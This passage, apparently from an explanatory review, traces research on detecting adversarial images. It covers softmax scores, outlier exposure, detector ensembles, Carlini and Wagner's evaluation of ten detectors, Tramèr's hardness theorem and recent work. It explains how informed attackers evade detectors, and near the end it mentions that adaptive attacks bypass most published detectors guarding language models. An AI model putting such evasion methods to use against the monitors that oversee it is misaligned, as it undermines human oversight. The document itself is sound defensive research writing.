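Some of the capsule network's advantage came from weak attacks. Capsules in one layer "vote" on the output of the next, and a repeated routing step weighs the votes. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing gave the attacker poor gradients, so they attacked the votes directly. On Fashion-MNIST this raised the undetected rate of an adaptive attack from 78.2% to 86.1%, with no obvious visual difference in the images.

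### The softmax score after 2017

Hendrycks's later detection work mostly went back to inputs that nobody had optimised against the detector. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the maximum softmax probability as a score but changed the classifier's training. They showed it a large set of unrelated images $x'$ and added a term that is smallest when the output for these is uniform:

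$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the extra training raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% on kinds of anomaly that were not in the added images. They kept AUROC and AUPR from the earlier papers and added the share of normal images flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies, which fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. They also tried noisy images as the outliers, much as in the abnormality module, but the network memorised the noise pattern and, unlike with varied real photographs, got no better at spotting new anomalies.

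The plain softmax score (MSP) is still the usual point of comparison. *SABRE* (2026) describes scores based on the classifier's response, beginning with MSP, as the earliest and still the most cited, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls MSP the de facto baseline. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes MSP in its comparison under OpenOOD, a common benchmark framework.

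The maximum softmax probability is no longer the best choice in many settings. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that it scales badly to large, difficult tasks, where the largest raw logit does better. But *VOLTA* also notes that many methods that outperform it on unfamiliar inputs are worse at detecting the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which was the other half of the 2016 problem. The weakness seen on blog posts also remains. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that scores computed from a trained classifier often stop improving when the unfamiliar inputs are close in meaning to the training classes.

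### Unusual inputs and chosen inputs

An anomaly benchmark measures a detector's average performance on inputs that people usually collect without using the detector, but an attacker needs only one input that the detector misses. If a detector misses one unusual image in a thousand, which would be an excellent benchmark result, someone who tries 5,000 such images at random has a better than 99% chance of finding one it misses. An attacker who follows the gradient can usually find one far more quickly than by trying images at random.

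Researchers can make the softmax score fail without altering any images, by choosing photographs that score high. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) started with photographs of things outside the thousand standard ImageNet classes, kept those that a common network, ResNet-50, confidently assigned to one of the classes, and picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. On this set, the softmax score of a ResNet-50 had an AUPR of 16.2%, where chance is about 16.7%. The score also did poorly with networks that had played no part in the selection, and a much larger one reached only 24.8%. Using the largest logit instead made the results slightly worse on average.

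The softmax score usually works on unusual inputs because they seldom contain the features that push one logit far above the rest. This is mostly a side effect of learning to tell the classes apart, since ordinary training has no objective that lowers confidence on unfamiliar images. Outlier Exposure adds one, but only for the images in its added set. An attacker can add the missing features directly. Raising the wrong class's logit fools the classifier and also makes the image less likely to be flagged. With a reconstruction detector, fooling the classifier and avoiding detection can conflict, because the image also has to match what the decoder produces for the wrong label. That may be why attacks on the capsule network sometimes made the image look like the wrong digit.

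By 2021 Hendrycks was treating adversarial attacks and anomaly detection as separate problems. He wrote the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with colleagues including Carlini, who had helped break the 2017 detectors. They put adversarial attacks under "Robustness" and anomaly detection under "Monitoring", but suggested combining the two by studying "adversarial anomalies", unusual inputs that are also designed to escape detection. They also questioned the focus on small distortions, because a malicious program doesn't have to resemble a harmless one as long as it gets past the detector. Having to make a larger change may therefore be no obstacle to such an attacker.

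## Combining detectors and testing them against informed attackers

Hendrycks and Gimpel expected that someone would find a way past each of their detectors. In their discussion they wrote that any narrow measure can be gamed, and suggested using several imperfect detectors together. They hoped that having to evade all of the detectors would force an attacker to change the image more and more conspicuously. They didn't build or test such a combination.

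Suppose a system flags an image whenever any one of its detectors does. An attacker then has to evade every detector, so the smallest successful change to an image is at least as large as the smallest one that evades the strongest detector alone. Adding a detector without changing the thresholds can't make attacks easier, but it may make them only slightly harder. It also adds false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 5% of clean images would together flag about 14% if their mistakes were independent. To get back to 5%, the defender would have to loosen the thresholds, which lets more attacks through.

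### The preprocessing example

Hendrycks and Gimpel describe a preliminary experiment with another defence that a combination might include. They squared the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, blurred the images slightly and took the square root. Adversarial images often stopped fooling the network, so a change of label could reveal the attack. An attacker who anticipated this step needed 35% more L2 distortion on average. They don't give the baseline, but if it was 0.43, as for their other CIFAR-10 images, the distortion would rise to about 0.58.

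Carlini and Wagner found that a similar defence, which replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 square before classification, did not increase the average distortion an informed attacker needed. When the attacker was unaware of the blur, it undid 80% of the attacks that had only just succeeded. But averaging over a square is the same operation as an extra convolutional layer, so an informed attacker can treat the blur and the classifier as one network.

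The description is too brief to tell whether the 35% comes from the squaring and the square root, from having to fool the network both with and without the preprocessing, or from a search that stopped before finding the smallest change.

### Three detectors at once

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), by He, Wei and colleagues, was the first paper to test detectors in combination. It combined three detectors, none of them Hendrycks and Gimpel's. Two were neural networks trained to distinguish clean from adversarial images, one using the image itself and the other using the classifier's inner layers. The third, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, measures how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images from the predicted class.

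The system flagged an image if any of the three detectors did. On CIFAR-10, attacks needed an average distortion of 0.11 with no detectors and 0.18 with all three, an increase of about 60%, but He and colleagues describe the distortion as still imperceptible.

Hendrycks and Gimpel suspected that images that fool one detector often fool others too. To check, they made images that evaded one detector and tried them on the other two. The table shows the share that got past each detector.

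| Images made to evade | Past the image network | Past the inner-layer network | Past the activation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Activation detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

About half the images that evaded one of the two neural networks also evaded the other, even though the attacker had not tried to evade both. Evading both on purpose therefore takes little extra distortion.

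This was a fairly easy combination to beat, however. Hendrycks and Gimpel had asked for "several strong but imperfect predictors", but the activation detector was already known to be useless on CIFAR-10. The other two detectors learn in much the same way from the same kind of examples. Fewer images might fool all the detectors if they had less in common.

He and colleagues also attacked feature squeezing, which is closer to the preprocessing example. It compares the classifier's output for an image with its outputs for a smoothed copy and for a copy with fewer colour levels. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier took an average distortion of 0.214 with no defence, 0.205 after smoothing and 0.945 after colour reduction. Evading the combined detector took only 0.601. An image that evades the combination should nearly always fool the classifier after colour reduction as well, so the search against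 colour reduction alone must have missed smaller changes that work. The distortion an attack needs is only an upper limit on what the best attack would need, and this applies to Hendrycks and Gimpel's 35% too.

### Many weak defences

Meng, Su and colleagues (not the Meng who co-invented MagNet) replied in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* that the earlier combinations had been too small. The objection isn't entirely fair, since one of the defences that He and colleagues broke was an ensemble of 21 classifiers.

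The Athena system trains many classifiers, each on images transformed in a different way, such as by rotation, shifting or denoising. It then combines their answers, for example by majority vote, to try to recover the right label instead of flagging the image. The idea is that a transformation can disrupt an attacker's carefully tuned changes to an image, and that different transformations disrupt different attacks. With 72 classifiers on MNIST, Athena worked well against attackers unaware of the defense, raising accuracy from 3% to 99% in the most extreme case.

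Against an attacker who knew the whole system, Athena's accuracy fell as low as 6%. Meng and colleagues argued that Athena was still useful because each of these images took about ten minutes to make and was heavily distorted. An added detector caught 89.8% of them. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) extended the tests to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, using 22 classifiers. When the L2 size of the change was limited to 5% of the L2 size of the image, 7.4% of the attacker's images fooled the vote. Raising the limit to 27.5% increased that share to 71.8%.

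These results resemble what Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped for, but the attack was crude. It added up fast gradient sign steps, each aimed at a single classifier, which probably wasted much of the distortion. A second attack in *ATHENA* optimised against the average of the classifiers. It succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more of them, without larger changes to the images. The attacker also didn't try to evade the added detector, which came from Feinman and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded both of that group's methods in 2017.

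### Ten detectors and five pieces of advice

Those two methods and the principal-component detector were among ten detection schemes that Carlini and Wagner studied. An informed attacker could evade all ten. By their count, five made attacks no harder and three made them only slightly harder. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against attackers unaware of them, because the inventors had tested them with weak attacks.

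The most effective detector on CIFAR-10 was Feinman and colleagues' other method, which uses dropout to switch off neurons at random. It runs an image through the network about 30 times with different neurons off, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. Evading it raised the average distortion about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work, but they still called these changes "entirely imperceptible". Two of the three limits in Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax experiment led to distortions of similar size, so those may have been imperceptible too.

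Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They found that their loss function was poorly suited to gradient descent, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not try to improve their attack on their own principal-component detector after it failed.

Carlini and Wagner ended their paper with five recommendations for anyone proposing a defence. The table compares them with what Hendrycks and Gimpel did for each detector.

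| Recommendation | Principal components | Softmax | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the strongest known attacks | Partly: one-step and basic iterative attacks | Partly: basic iterative attack | Partly: basic iterative attack |
| Show that informed attacks fail | Tried, with a poor search | Tried; attacks mostly succeeded with more distortion | Not tried |
| Report true and false positive rates | No, only AUROC and AUPR | No | No, only AUROC and AUPR |
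| Test on more than MNIST | Yes, three datasets | Yes, CIFAR-10 | No |
| Release the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper does better on this list than many of its contemporaries. Its first page links to a public code repository, whereas seven of the ten schemes had no released code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it. Timing partly explains the choice of attack, since Carlini and Wagner's attack had been public for only seven months when the paper's final version appeared.

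The missing error rates matter because a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when it is set to flag few clean images. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of clean images. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 92.8%, like the principal-component detector on CIFAR-10, would catch about 40% of attacks at that false-alarm rate.

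### Better tests, same result

Researchers quickly took up the advice about informed attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, they tried adaptive attacks on almost none of the new defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose original adaptive attacks had been too weak. Some researchers had reused an attack designed for an older defence. Others had combined so many terms in one loss function that gradient descent was unlikely to satisfy them all, or had used a loss that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success.

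The Odds are Odd, one of the thirteen, adds random noise to an image and flags it if the logits shift in an unusual way. Its inventors reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are easy to spot because they are either very close to a decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label, or classified with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead made images whose logits resembled those of a clean image from another class, and the detection rate fell to 17%.

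A version that combined ten kinds of noise did worse, catching 10%, because keeping the same false-alarm rate required adjusting its thresholds. A refined attack reduced detection to zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax detector also relied on a quirk of the attack, which produced images that the classifier labeled with low confidence.

The defence that held up better trains a separate detector for each class on images that an attacker keeps altering during training. When the detectors flagged 5% of clean images, the accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues doubted they could push the accuracy much lower. But 37% was still below what adversarial training achieves without a detector, by training the classifier itself on adversarial images with their correct labels.

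### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it is to detect adversarial images than to label them correctly. People had usually assumed that detection was easier. Here a "detector" is a whole system that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

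Tramèr uses such a system to build a classifier that never rejects an image. Given an image $\hat{x}$, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label the detector gives that image.

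This classifier is correct whenever an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the detector accepts gets the correct label, so $x'$ does too. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$ straight away, its label is correct for the same reason.

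The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector robust at $\epsilon$. Both constructions are very slow because they require searching every image within a given distance, which is intractable for a neural network.

The theorem also covers combinations of detectors. A classifier with ten detectors attached still either labels an image or rejects it, so it counts as one detector. If the combination were robust at some distance, there would also be a slow classifier that is robust at half that distance.

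Tramèr used this to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, including Hendrycks and Gimpel's, the results implied that one could build a slow classifier far more robust than the best known ones, a breakthrough none of the inventors had claimed. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for changes of up to 10/255 per pixel implied at least 76% accuracy under attacks half that size, while the best classifier reached 30%.

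That figure apparently comes from the perfect AUROC against fast gradient sign images. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not claim to catch every possible change of that size, and they tested on the smaller images in Tiny-ImageNet. Tramèr treats a score against fixed attacks as an estimate of performance against the worst attack, which favors the detector. The comparison is good evidence that the score can't be used to estimate worst-case performance.

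A detector can pass the check and still not work. The Odds are Odd was one of the two that passed, although Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The theorem leaves open the possibility of robust detection. A slow but very robust classifier might exist, and then a strong detector could too. Tramèr doubts that computing power alone would produce such a classifier, because current robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data. The theorem also allows detection to work at twice the distance that classification does, and results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier was correct on 39% of images under changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for adversarial patches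 (small printed or pasted patterns) does not.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

New detectors still appear, and their developers now test them much as Carlini and Wagner recommended. *Learning to Verify* (2026) proposes one but acknowledges that detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker knows everything. It recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attacks succeed, so that readers don't mistake the failure of a weak attack for evidence of a strong detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) adapts a detector built for one network to work with another, and its final evaluation includes attacks on the classifier and detector together.

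*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how adaptive attacks keep breaking new defences, and concludes that none yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training has withstood adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on clean images. Detectors that guard language models are also vulnerable, and adaptive attacks have bypassed most of the published defences tested. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) again proposes combining independent signals.

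Results for adversarial patches are more mixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, but that some held up fairly well, including defences based on properties that all patches share and one that uses a randomised image generator. Randomness makes an adaptive attack harder to train, so a better attack might remove some of the randomised defence's advantage.

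"Stateful" detectors look for sequences of similar images instead of judging each image alone. An attacker without a copy of the network has to send it many such images and learn from the answers. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two standard attacks of this kind never succeeded against the proposed detector. On ImageNet, the same attacks beat an older system, Blacklight, 35% and 55% of the time. An adaptive attack called OARS got past the new detector only by adding a lot of noise, which the paper argues defeats the purpose of the attack. This result is close to Hendrycks and Gimpel's original claim, but it rests on one adaptive attack and a less capable attacker than Carlini and Wagner assumed. An attacker with a copy of the network could search in private and submit only the finished image.
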